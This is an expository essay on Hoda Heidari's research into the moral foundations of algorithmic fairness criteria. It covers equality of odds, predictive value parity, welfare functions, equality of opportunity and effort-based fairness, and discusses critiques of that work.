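# Hoda Heidari's research on algorithmic fairness and its moral foundations

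## The fairness criteria and moral theories that Heidari's work connects

Hoda Heidari is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the fairness of decisions based on machine learning. Banks, courts and employers use statistical models to predict who will repay a loan, commit another crime or do well in a job. The models' mistakes can fall more heavily on one racial group, or on women. Over the past decade or so, computer scientists have proposed many formulas for testing whether a model is fair to the groups it affects. Heidari asks what someone must believe morally for one of these formulas to be the right test, and she looks for answers mostly in welfare economics and political philosophy.

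Heidari wrote her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania under Michael Kearns and Ali Jadbabaie. Her early papers dealt with contagion in networks, prediction markets and auctions, and dblp lists her first paper on fairness, about regression, in 2017. According to her University of Illinois profile, she then spent two years at ETH Zurich with the machine-learning researcher Andreas Krause, followed by a postdoc at Cornell with Jon Kleinberg, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy. She is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, with appointments in the Machine Learning Department and the Institute for Software, Systems, and Society. Her West Virginia University biography gives her current focus as the risks and benefits of general-purpose AI, so fairness is now one part of a wider programme.

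Heidari set out the fairness agenda in a 2018 workshop talk, *What Can Fair ML Learn from Economic Theories of Distributive Justice?*, at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Economists have long measured income inequality and have worked out which axioms a sensible measure should satisfy. Heidari proposed applying the same measures to the gains and losses people get from predictions, between individuals as well as between groups. She proposed social welfare functions, which rank whole distributions of benefit, as a practical way to limit inequality between individuals. She also interpreted the existing fairness criteria as special cases of economists' models of equality of opportunity, hoping to make the criteria's moral assumptions explicit.

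### The group criteria and their conflict

Most of the criteria compare protected groups, which are defined by a trait such as race or gender that should not affect how people are treated. They also use each person's true label, Y, which is the outcome in the data (such as whether a borrower repaid), and predicted label, Ŷ, which is the outcome the model assigns. Below, a and b are two groups, and 1 is the favourable value of either label.

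Statistical parity requires that each group receive the favourable prediction at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | b).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to statistical parity. First, a bank could choose creditworthy applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, and still pass as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill will if the bank has little data on one of the groups. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, statistical parity rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly.

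Equality of odds, which philosophers tend to call separation, brings in the true label. People with the same true label must face the same error rates whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The formula equalises true positive rates across groups (the share of good borrowers who get the loan) when y = 1, and false positive rates (the share of bad borrowers who get it) when y = 0. A perfect predictor always satisfies both conditions.

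Predictive value parity, or sufficiency, turns the condition round. It starts from the prediction and requires that a given prediction be correct equally often in each group:

P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, a) = P(Y = y | Ŷ = y, b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equality of odds and predictive value parity can lead to very different judgments of the same model, even though both seem to require that it work equally well for everyone. This happened in a 2016 public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. As the entry *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica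 was in effect holding COMPAS to equality of odds, while the tool's defenders pointed to something very close to predictive value parity.

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) adapts a cleaner example from the philosopher Robert Long. A fallible grader marks 606 exam papers, 303 from Buddhist students and 303 from Muslim students. Each paper deserves an A or a B, and the grader has to guess which.

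| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| True A papers, graded A | 2 | 200 |
| True B papers, graded A | 1 | 100 |
| True A papers, graded B | 100 | 1 |
| True B papers, graded B | 200 | 2 |
| Share of A grades that are correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of B grades that are correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Share of true A papers graded A | 2/102 | 200/201 |
| Share of true B papers graded A | 1/201 | 100/102 |

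In both groups, any given grade is correct two-thirds of the time, so predictive value parity holds exactly. But a Buddhist student who writes an A paper has about a 2% chance of getting an A, while a Muslim student who writes one is almost certain to get it. Muslim students who write B papers also nearly always get an A.

The trouble comes from the base rates, the shares of true A papers in each group: 102 of 303 among the Buddhist students and 201 of 303 among the Muslim students. Suppose that in both groups a share p of the A grades and a share q of the B grades are correct, and that the grader gives A's at rate r in a particular group. The base rate in that group must then be pr + (1 − q)(1 − r), and the true positive rate is

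pr / (pr + (1 − q)(1 − r)).

When p = q = 2/3, the true positive rate is 2/102 if r = 3/303 and 200/201 if r = 300/303. If p and q are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, r must differ too. Provided the grader gets some grades of each kind right, a higher r raises the true positive rate unless every B grade is correct, and raises the false positive rate unless every A grade is correct. Equality of odds therefore fails unless the grader makes no mistakes.

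Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result for risk scores. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should turn out positive. The other two are that average scores should be equal across groups among people who turn out positive, and also among those who turn out negative. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, a method can meet the conditions without being useful, for example by giving everybody the same score. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges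 as well as software.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately made no recommendation about which condition to give up, and philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about it since. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that fairness requires only one of the statistical criteria, calibration within groups. Ben Green and Lily Hu doubt that the theorem shows fairness to be impossible, since it concerns a conflict between statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the disagreement to people not saying what they think fairness requires. That seems right, and it is also why a theorem can't settle the matter. Someone has to explain why a student's true grade, or the grader's prediction of it, should determine what the student can expect.

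### Welfare and the veil of ignorance

The group criteria also don't measure how well off anyone is. A lender can achieve equality of odds by treating the better-served group worse. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Welfare economists avoid this problem by ranking entire distributions, which requires a number for each person's gain. Heidari's work uses a benefit function to calculate that number from the person's predicted and true labels. One simple choice is the predicted label minus the true label, so someone who gets a higher salary than they deserve has a positive benefit.

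A social welfare function then takes everyone's benefits and returns a ranking of distributions. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, list the axioms that economists usually impose:

- If everyone gains, welfare goes up.
- It makes no difference which person has which benefit.
- People whose benefit is the same under both options have no influence on the choice between them.
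- Multiplying all benefits by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone.

Together with continuity, these leave a single family of functions with one free parameter, α. If b is a person's benefit, welfare is the sum over all people of b^α when α is positive, log b when α is zero, and −b^α when α is negative. Lower values of α give more weight to people who have little.

The choice of α can change which model ranks highest, and the axioms alone don't determine which model is fair. Suppose one model gives two people benefits of 0 and 16, another gives them 4 and 9, and a third gives them 5 and 5. With α = 1, welfare is the sum of the benefits, so the first model ranks highest with 16, against 13 and 10. With α = ½, welfare is the sum of the benefits' square roots, which is 4, 5 and about 4.5, so the second model ranks highest. As α falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person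 counts (with ties decided by the next worst off), so the third model ranks highest.

The usual argument for a particular answer is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which someone chooses rules without knowing which person they will be. Two thinkers set it up differently. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser who knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not their own identity. With an equal chance of being anybody, a rational chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is also the highest average utility. Such a chooser can still be averse to risk. If utility grows like the square root of benefit, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, Harsanyi's chooser prefers benefits of 4 and 9 for two people to benefits of 0 and 16.

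John Rawls, the political philosopher who made the veil famous, withheld much more knowledge from the people choosing behind it. According to *Original Position* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they don't know their talents, their values or the history of their society. They know only general facts and that they will need basic goods such as rights, opportunities and income. Rawls defended a difference principle, under which inequalities are acceptable only if the arrangement does the most for the worst-off position. In the example, that arrangement is 5 and 5. Harsanyi replied that people behind the veil would choose to maximize average utility, and Amartya Sen replied that they might not settle on any one principle.

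One reason Rawls wanted a thicker veil is that Harsanyi's chooser takes people's preferences as they stand, including racial prejudices learned from an unjust society. A benefit function in machine learning has a similar weakness if it treats the true label as what a person deserves, because past discrimination may have shaped the label. Heidari and colleagues appeal to Rawls for the idea of the veil, but their fairness measure follows Harsanyi in using the expected utility of a randomly chosen, risk-averse person. The measure captures Rawls's concern for the worst off only in the limiting case of very low α.

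### Two versions of equality of opportunity

Equality of opportunity is the ideal that outcomes may depend on what people are accountable for, but not on their circumstances. Economists describe a person's situation by circumstance, c, and effort, e. Circumstance covers the factors the person is not accountable for, such as the family they were born into, and effort covers everything that can justify inequality. On Rawls's view, effort includes native talent as well as hard work, so the word is misleading. Which factors count as circumstance and which as effort is a moral question, and the economist John Roemer proposed that each society decide it democratically.

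Equality of opportunity comes in weaker and stronger forms. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2019), Heidari, Loi and colleagues start with the libertarian form, which would let a company use any data it legitimately holds, including race and gender. Formal equality of opportunity forbids direct discrimination. In machine learning, this corresponds to withholding the protected trait from the model. Withholding gender does little for women whom prejudice kept out of higher education if the model applies the same educational requirement to everyone. Hardt and colleagues also note that a model can often infer the trait from other features. Substantive equality of opportunity goes further and requires fair access to the qualifications themselves.

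Heidari's paper concentrates on two substantive versions. Let F(u | c, e) be the distribution of utility u among people with circumstance c and effort e. The Rawlsian version requires

F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

for every level of effort and any two circumstances c and c′. People who have made the same effort should have the same prospects. This assumes that effort is a quantity one can compare directly across groups, and that circumstance has not already affected it. (The name refers to Rawls's principle about access to social positions; the difference principle is a separate part of his theory.)

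The luck egalitarian version, which follows Roemer, drops that assumption. If one group has had a harder time getting an education, its members will on average be less educated. Roemer treats that difference as a fact about the group, for which no individual member is responsible. He therefore measures effort by a person's rank, π, within their own group, and requires F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π).

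Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Of the women, Alice has 5 years and Anna has 3. Of the men, Bob has 5 and Ben has 7. Under the Rawlsian version, Alice must have the same prospects as Bob, unaffected by sexism, because both have 5 years. Under the luck egalitarian version, Alice must have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their own gender. Bob, who ranks second among the men, may then end up with a worse job than Alice even though they have the same education.

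Which treatment looks fair depends on why the women have fewer years of schooling. If barriers explain the whole gap, Alice's 5 years are as much of an achievement as Ben's 7, and comparing her with Bob undervalues them. If some of the gap comes from choices people should be held responsible for, ranking within groups removes that part too, and Bob has reason to object. The data on education and gender can't show which explanation is right. The 2019 paper uses the same contrast to interpret the conflict between the statistical criteria, matching equality of odds to the Rawlsian version and predictive value parity to the luck egalitarian one.

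Readers from computer science may know the phrase "equality of opportunity" in a much narrower sense. Hardt and colleagues used it for a relaxed form of equality of odds that equalises only true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan should be equally likely to get one, with no condition on those who would default. In the exam example, that criterion would compare 2/102 with 200/201 and ignore the B papers that received an A. Heidari's 2018 paper on the veil of ignorance uses the phrase for equal "false positive/false negative rates", while her 2019 paper uses it only for the philosophical ideal and mentions the narrower meaning in a footnote.

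## Welfare and equality of opportunity as readings of fairness, 2018 to 2019

Equality of odds is a yes-or-no condition, so it can't rank two models that both fail it. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to decide which of the two is more unfair. They gave each person a benefit of Ŷ − Y + 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label and Y is the true one. The benefit is 2 for someone who gets the favourable label without deserving it, 1 for anyone with the correct label, and 0 for someone who deserves the favourable label and doesn't get it. They then measured how unequal these benefits are with generalized entropy, a family of indices that economists use to measure income inequality. Their version adds up (b/μ)² − 1 over all n people and divides the total by 2n, where b is a person's benefit and μ is the average benefit.

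The index is the exact sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. The between-group part is the inequality that remains when each person's benefit is replaced with their group's average. Speicher and colleagues give an example with ten people in three groups. Their first classifier produces benefits of 1 and 1 in one group, 1, 0, 2 and 2 in another, and 1, 1, 1 and 0 in the last. Total unfairness is 0.2, of which only 0.025 is between groups. Their second classifier produces an average benefit of exactly 1 in every group, so someone who looked only at group averages would choose it, even though its total unfairness is higher, at 0.3.

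Real data showed a similar pattern. When Speicher and colleagues varied the cut-off of a model trained on the COMPAS data, its total unfairness peaked near 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and gender never rose above about 0.01. Forcing a model to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants increased inequality among white defendants and, over part of the range, total inequality. These results do not clearly count against the group criteria, because errors that follow race may continue an old injustice in a way that errors unrelated to race do not, and the index adds up both in the same unit.

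An inequality index also can't distinguish a model that gives everyone a benefit of 0.8 from one that gives everyone 1. In *Economic Theories of Distributive Justice for Fair Machine Learning*, Gummadi and Heidari (2019) mention that nobody had an efficient way to keep such an index below a chosen limit during training. Social welfare functions seemed to solve both problems.

### Choosing a model behind the veil

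In their 2018 paper on the veil of ignorance, Heidari and colleagues turn each person's benefit b into a utility of b^α, with α between 0 and 1, and take the average over everyone. To train a model h, they minimise its prediction error L(h) while keeping average utility above a floor τ:

minimise L(h) subject to (1/n) Σ bᵢ^α ≥ τ.

For linear regression with benefits of Ŷ − Y + 1 this is a convex problem, which standard software can solve efficiently and exactly.

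The paper illustrates the measure with four models that affect five people. With α = 0.5, utility is the square root of benefit.

| Model | Benefits | Average benefit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.996 |

A scores higher than B, and C higher than D, because the more equal of two distributions with the same average gets the higher score. D also scores higher than A, even though A is perfectly equal, because D has a higher average. Heidari and colleagues explain this partly by saying that D is less risky, which seems wrong, since a person behind the veil is certain to get 0.8 under A. A chooser who didn't mind risk at all would prefer D by slightly more.

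The comparison of A and D also shows how far the measure is from Rawls's concern for the worst off. The worst-off person gets 0.8 under A and 0.78 under D, so a rule that puts the worst off first has to choose A. The family of welfare functions ranks A above D only when α is below about −64, but the paper by Heidari and colleagues keeps α above 0 and gives everyone the same attitude to risk. One NeurIPS reviewer was not convinced that the paper's notion of fairness was "individual", because the floor applies only to the sum of utilities and protects no particular person.

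Heidari and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data about 5,278 defendants and on Communities and Crime, a dataset for predicting violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities. They reversed the labels in both so that higher values are better. As they raised the floor, inequality between individuals fell on both datasets. The gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates also narrowed, as did the equivalent gaps in the crime regression, though the gap in over-prediction never quite closed. Accuracy fell, especially at low values of α.

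Much of this improvement occurs because welfare is highest when everyone gets the best possible label, and a high floor pushes the model in that direction. If nobody gets a label below their true one, the gap in false negative rates disappears. In regression, the model can meet a high floor by raising its intercept, the constant it adds to every prediction. The paper proves that when the labels are an exact linear function of the features, the best solution for any τ above 1 is the perfect prediction plus τ^(1/α) − 1 for everyone. With α = 0.5 and τ = 1.1, every prediction rises by 0.21, and the difference between two groups' average predictions does not change. On the crime data, that difference shrank at first and then grew back as the floor rose.

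A bank can't approve everyone, and a court that released every defendant would put other people at risk. The welfare measure doesn't account for either problem, so only the prediction error keeps the model from approving or releasing everyone. In the classification experiments, the exact optimization problem isn't convex because the decision is yes or no, so Heidari and colleagues apply the welfare floor to a continuous score instead. The decisions people receive may therefore fall short of the floor.

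The paper ended with a plan to study how people perceive fairness, using behavioural theories such as prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices. In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) start from the finding that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. This implies that if one of 100 people must suffer a harm, the total perceived harm is lowest when two people bear nearly all the risk, with roughly even chances. It is higher if one person is certain to be harmed or if the victim is chosen by lottery from all 100. They offer this as an explanation of policies such as the American military draft, which concentrated the risk on certain ages, and make no recommendation.

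### The moral assumption behind each criterion

A welfare function counts a benefit the same whether or not the person has a claim to it. Such claims are central to equality of opportunity, which Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues applied to prediction in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity*. They posted this paper, the one with the four job applicants, in 2018 and presented it in 2019.

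They distinguish two quantities for each person. Actual utility, A, is what the person gets as a result of the prediction, such as the salary a model assigns. Effort-based utility, D, is what the person should get given only the things they are accountable for, such as their education and experience. The difference, U = A − D, is the person's advantage. It is positive for someone who earns more than they should and negative for someone who earns less. Fairness then requires that people with the same D have the same prospects of advantage whatever their circumstances. Different choices of A and D produce different criteria:

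| Criterion | Effort-based utility D | Actual utility A | Version of equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | the same for everyone (0) | (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Statistical parity | the same for everyone (1) | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equality of odds | Y | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | Ŷ | Y | luck egalitarian |

The derivation of equality of odds is short. For any two groups a and b, any effort-based utility d and any level of advantage u, the Rawlsian version requires

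P(U ≤ u | a, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | b, D = d).

Put D = Y and A = Ŷ, so that U = Ŷ − Y:

P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | b, Y = y).

Among people with Y = y, the true label is a fixed number, and one can move it to the other side:

P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | b, Y = y).

Since Ŷ is either 0 or 1, both sides are 0 when u + y is negative and 1 when u + y is at least 1. The only case with any content is in between, where Ŷ ≤ u + y means that Ŷ = 0. (Taking u = −y gives this case for each true label.) So the condition becomes

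P(Ŷ = 0 | a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 0 | b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The probabilities of Ŷ = 0 and Ŷ = 1 add up to 1, so the same equation holds for Ŷ = 1, which is equality of odds. Every step also works in reverse.

Subtracting D in A − D can't make two utility distributions equal or unequal among people with the same D, because it shifts everyone's utility by the same amount. The criterion depends on which people one decides to compare. If D were shoe size, the same algebra would yield a criterion that compares people with the same shoe size. The result therefore shows that a defender of equality of odds has to believe that people with the same true label are equally deserving, but it doesn't provide reasons for believing this. Heidari and colleagues are clear about this, and warn that past injustice may have shaped the labels.

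The assumptions in the table's other rows are easier to doubt. Statistical parity treats everyone as equally deserving. Equal accuracy counts every error as the same kind of advantage, so it does not distinguish an employee who earns too much from one who earns too little.

Predictive value parity assumes that people are accountable for their predicted label and that their utility comes from their true label. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the first assumption with drunk driving, which the law punishes for the risk taken even if the driver gets home safely. Their example of both assumptions is an online course that gives students a forecast of whether they would pass an oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so their utility depends on the real result rather than the forecast itself. The forecast is based on how they studied, for which they are plausibly responsible.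 The second assumption doesn't fit loans, because the applicant's benefit comes from the bank's decision.

Calling this criterion luck egalitarian raises a further problem. Roemer compares people who have the same rank within their own group. The proof treats the two predicted labels as the only two ranks, but a label can correspond to very different ranks in different groups. In the exam example above, the grader gives an A to 3 of the 303 Buddhist students and to 300 of the 303 Muslim students. The median Buddhist student has a B, and the median Muslim student has an A. Roemer would compare these two students, whereas predictive value parity compares everyone who has an A. It therefore leaves out the adjustment for group differences that was Roemer's reason for using ranks.

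The table can also be used to interpret the impossibility results. Equality of odds assumes that people are accountable for their true label, and predictive value parity assumes that they are accountable for their predicted one. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both criteria at once. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica would be holding defendants accountable for whether they went on to reoffend, and the tool's defenders for their estimated risk. This argument is a good reason not to regret lacking a model that satisfies both criteria. It is less helpful to someone who rejects both assumptions and so needs a D that isn't in the table. Someone might reject both because the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, which affects who gets rearrested.

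### A measure without effort

Heidari and colleagues also propose a new measure, based on Roemer, for tasks such as regression in which people can have many different ranks. Ideally, a model would do as well as possible for the worst-off group at every rank of effort. No single model can generally do this, so they borrow one of Roemer's compromises. They average each group's expected utility over all ranks and choose the model for which the lowest of these averages is highest:

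maximise over h the minimum over groups z of ∫₀¹ v(z, π, h) dπ,

where v(z, π, h) is the expected utility of people at rank π in group z.

Averaging utility over all the ranks in a group gives the group's average utility, so the rule becomes to maximise the average utility of the worst-off group. Heidari and colleagues present this as a convenience, since nobody has to specify D to compare ranks. But it also means that the measure can't detect the unfairness that worried Roemer. Suppose the harder-working of two women gets a utility of 1 and the other gets 0, while the harder-working of two men gets 0 and the other gets 1. Each group averages ½, so the score is the same as if the harder worker had done better in both groups. Another of Roemer's proposals takes the minimum across groups at each rank before averaging, and it would score the first arrangement 0 and the second ½. Heidari and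 colleagues mention this option in a footnote and say they chose their own measure for computational simplicity.

The experiment uses the Communities and Crime data again. The baseline method pushes the average prediction upwards, which amounts to using the veil of ignorance measure with α = 1. It quickly closed the gaps in over- and under-prediction between majority-white neighbourhoods and the rest, but the average utility of the worse-off group was very low. Heidari and colleagues conclude that using a fairness measure whose moral assumptions don't hold can have "devastating consequences" for a disadvantaged group.

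The experiment can't support a claim that strong. It judges both methods by the average utility of the worse-off group, which the new method maximises and the baseline ignores. The utilities, moreover, were "made up for illustration purposes only", as the authors say. With Y running from 0 for the most crime to 1 for the least, they are:

- 1 + 0.5ŶY − 0.5Ŷ for majority-white neighbourhoods
- 1 + 3ŶY + 2Ŷ − Y for the others

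If every prediction is correct, the first formula never gives more than 1 and the second never gives less than 1. Increasing the predictions lowers the first and raises the second. So the group that suffers under the baseline appears to be the majority-white neighbourhoods, which are not the protected group in the experiment. The result shows that a model can score well on one measure and badly on another, but it contains no evidence that anyone's welfare would suffer.

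### Objections from political philosophy

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), two computer scientists and a philosopher, made the most sustained criticism of the 2019 paper in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*. They agree that equality of opportunity is the right principle to start from, but object to turning the moral argument into proofs, because a practitioner can follow the algebra without noticing the moral commitments they are making. They also deny that the libertarian view is a form of equality of opportunity, since it doesn't equalise anything. At this stage they still described statistical parity and equality of odds as ways of codifying Rawls, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group.

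A year later, in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich withdrew that concession and claimed to find "critical mistakes" in the framework of Heidari and colleagues. The main one, they argue, is that it applies Rawls's principle to a single decision. Rawls wanted equally talented and motivated children to have equal prospects over their lives, which depends on schools and families long before anyone applies for a loan. They add that even economists' versions of Rawls don't treat effort as an absolute quantity, though they accept Heidari and colleagues' account of Roemer. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) disputes the mapping on different grounds, arguing that if opportunities were truly equal, we should expect statistical parity, perhaps among people who are alike in relevant respects, rather than equal error rates.

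The objection about single decisions seems right, because equality of odds can hold perfectly in a society where most children from one group never had a chance to become qualified. Heidari and colleagues could reply that they borrowed only the form of Rawls's principle, but then the name "Rawlsian" makes the criterion seem more authoritative than the proof justifies.

The alternative that Arif Khan and colleagues propose sorts theories by whether they look backward or forward, and by whether they concern one contest or a whole life. They illustrate it with a college that admits students on a test score, where one group scores lower because of its circumstances:

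- A formal approach rewards past performance and sets one cut-off for everyone, which excludes almost all of the lower-scoring group. They associate it with calibration and predictive value parity.
- A "formal-plus" approach, from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, tries to predict future performance without errors that follow group membership, and may use a different cut-off for each group. They associate it with equality of odds.
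- A luck egalitarian approach admits people at the same percentile of their own group.
- A Rawlsian approach may admit the same people, but it also gives those from the disadvantaged group tutoring and scholarships, so that they have an equal chance of succeeding afterwards.

They read the impossibility results as a conflict between the first two approaches. On their view, when people's life chances have been unequal, a contest can't both reward past qualifications and estimate future success fairly. The idea is attractive, but the mathematics doesn't imply it, just as it doesn't imply Heidari's reading. The formulas don't tie one criterion to the past and the other to the future. Calibration and equality of odds use the same score and the same outcome, which in the COMPAS case is future reoffending.

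Their Rawlsian approach, a more useful difference from the 2019 paper, depends on what happens to students after the college admits them. A criterion that compares predictions with labels at one moment cannot take that into account.

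## Effort, social learning and mobility: fairness over time, 2019 to 2021

Heidari had already begun to study what happens after a decision. In *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019) look at what people would have to do to get a better prediction. Equality of odds can hold even if members of one group can overturn a mistaken rejection by taking a short course, while members of the other would need years of work.

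### The effort needed for a better prediction

Suppose a student considers raising a feature such as weekly study hours from x to x′. Heidari and colleagues define the effort as the rise in the student's rank within their own group s:

effort = max{0, Q_s(x′) − Q_s(x)},

where Q_s(x) is the quantile of x in that group. This is Roemer's idea of measuring effort by rank, so the same extra hours count as more effort in a group where few people manage them. If several features change, the total effort is an average over all the features. Changing a fixed trait such as race takes infinite effort. The reward is the resulting rise in benefit, which in the paper's experiments is simply the rise in the predicted label, and utility is reward minus effort.

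Suppose that studying ten hours a week instead of five would raise any student's prediction by 0.3. The extra study would move one student from the 40th to the 60th percentile of her group, so her effort is 0.2 and her utility is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. It would move a student in another group from the 50th to the 95th percentile of his, so his effort is 0.45 and his utility is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15. Only the first student gains by studying more, although both predictions would rise by the same amount.

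Heidari and colleagues propose three measures of effort unfairness, each comparing an average across groups. The last two columns below apply these measures to the two students, assuming that each student is typical of their group and can only choose between five and ten hours.

| Measure | What it compares | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-effort | highest reward for a limited effort (here 0.25) | 0.3 | 0 |
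| Threshold-reward | least effort for a given reward (here 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Effort-reward | highest utility | 0.1 | 0 |

They tested the measures on data about 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools, using a neural network, a linear regression and a decision tree to predict final grades out of 20. With the first two measures, the models' ranking depended on the chosen limit or threshold. The same linear regression could look unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the reward threshold.

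The effort-reward measure avoids this choice, but it requires deciding how much effort a unit of reward is worth. If the school marked out of 100 instead of 20, rewards would be five times as large while efforts stayed the same, so more students would appear to gain from studying.

The paper's best evidence that error measures can miss effort comes from two further linear models with similar errors, measured here in grade points:

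| | Changeable features only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for women | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| Average error for men | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Gap between groups in over-prediction | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Gap between groups in under-prediction | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Effort-reward unfairness | 0.04 | 0.53 |

An extra unit of study time adds 1.6 points to the prediction in the first model and only 0.4 in the second, which also uses sex and parents' education. But Heidari and colleagues trained the second model with a much stronger penalty on large weights, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from using fixed traits. Still, the comparison shows that two models can make similar errors and give people very different reasons to improve.

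### Imitating role models

The second half of the paper simulates how people respond. It draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of social learning, in which people copy others they identify with and see rewarded. Each student looks at everyone in the data and picks the role model whose qualifications would bring the highest utility. If that utility is positive, the student acquires those qualifications. Copying someone from another group takes a lot of effort, so students mostly copy members of their own group.

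Heidari and colleagues then compare the population before and after, using measures that sociologists developed for residential segregation. Similarity of qualifications takes the place of distance between homes:

- Evenness is about whether women and men are spread in the same proportions across "neighbourhoods". Each neighbourhood consists of the people closest to one of the imitated role models.
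- Centralisation is the share of women whose predicted grade is above the average.
- Clustering is the extent to which the people most similar to women are other women.

Segregation could rise or fall depending on the model. Heidari and colleagues regard it as a useful warning sign but not as unfair in itself, since groups may willingly specialise in different things.

They also trained linear regressions under the welfare constraint from the veil of ignorance paper. A mild constraint made women considerably less clustered, but a strict one could leave them more clustered than at the start. Evenness hardly changed in either case. Heidari and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A woman who gets a good prediction because of the constraint has less reason to improve, but she also becomes a role model for other women, who may improve by copying her.

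Economists had found a similar conflict in affirmative action. If employers expect few members of a group to be qualified, its members have little reason to acquire skills, and the expectation comes true. A hiring quota can break this cycle. But Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that a quota can also reduce the group's incentive to acquire skills, because an employer who stays pessimistic may fill it by lowering the standard for the group. They called this patronisation. Kim-Sau Chung formalised the opposing argument about role models in 2000.

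The explanation fits hiring better than it fits the regression experiment. Someone who has already been hired has nothing more to gain from the hiring decision. In the experiment, the reward is the difference between two predicted grades, so a student whose prediction rises by two points whatever she does has as much to gain from studying as before. In a linear model, the constraint can therefore affect imitation only by changing the weights on the features.

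Heidari and colleagues left experiments on their behavioural model to future work, and later studies test it only indirectly. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) attributes about 62% of strategic choices to imitation, but cites experiments in which people often copied what others did rather than what earned high payoffs. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found that participants with information about a classifier's feature weights tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one.

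Both findings count against the assumption that people pick the role model who would benefit them most. Heidari and colleagues suggest that lenders or schools could help people find that role model by telling them which changes would help most, but this only works if people follow the advice. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) makes a more modest assumption, that people work out the decision rule from what they see among their peers. Groups whose peers show them different things may then improve by different amounts.

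### Rival measures of effort

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019) took a causal approach in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, asking how much a legitimate variable would have to change for a particular person to reach a given outcome. Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022) made the most direct challenge to the 2019 measures in *Equal Improvability*. They point out that bounded-effort unfairness averages over the whole group, including people the model has already accepted. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, and a certain effort would get ten rejected people accepted in each. Bounded-effort unfairness is then zero. But if the model rejected 50 people in one group and 20 in the other, that effort would help 20% of those rejected in the first group and 50% in the second.

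Equal improvability requires these last two percentages to be the same. This seems a better test of whether rejected people could be accepted through effort, but it ignores differences in rejection rates. If effort could help 10 of the 50 people rejected in one group and 4 of the 20 in the other, the criterion would hold, even though the model rejects the first group two and a half times as often. Guldogan and colleagues prove that a model that satisfies any two of statistical parity, bounded-effort fairness and equal improvability also satisfies the third.

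In their simulations, equal improvability brought the two groups' qualifications together faster than the bounded-effort criterion did. In the main simulation, rejected people try harder the closer they are to the cut-off, an assumption that favours a criterion based on how many people are within reach of it. They report that equal improvability also helped under a second set of dynamics.

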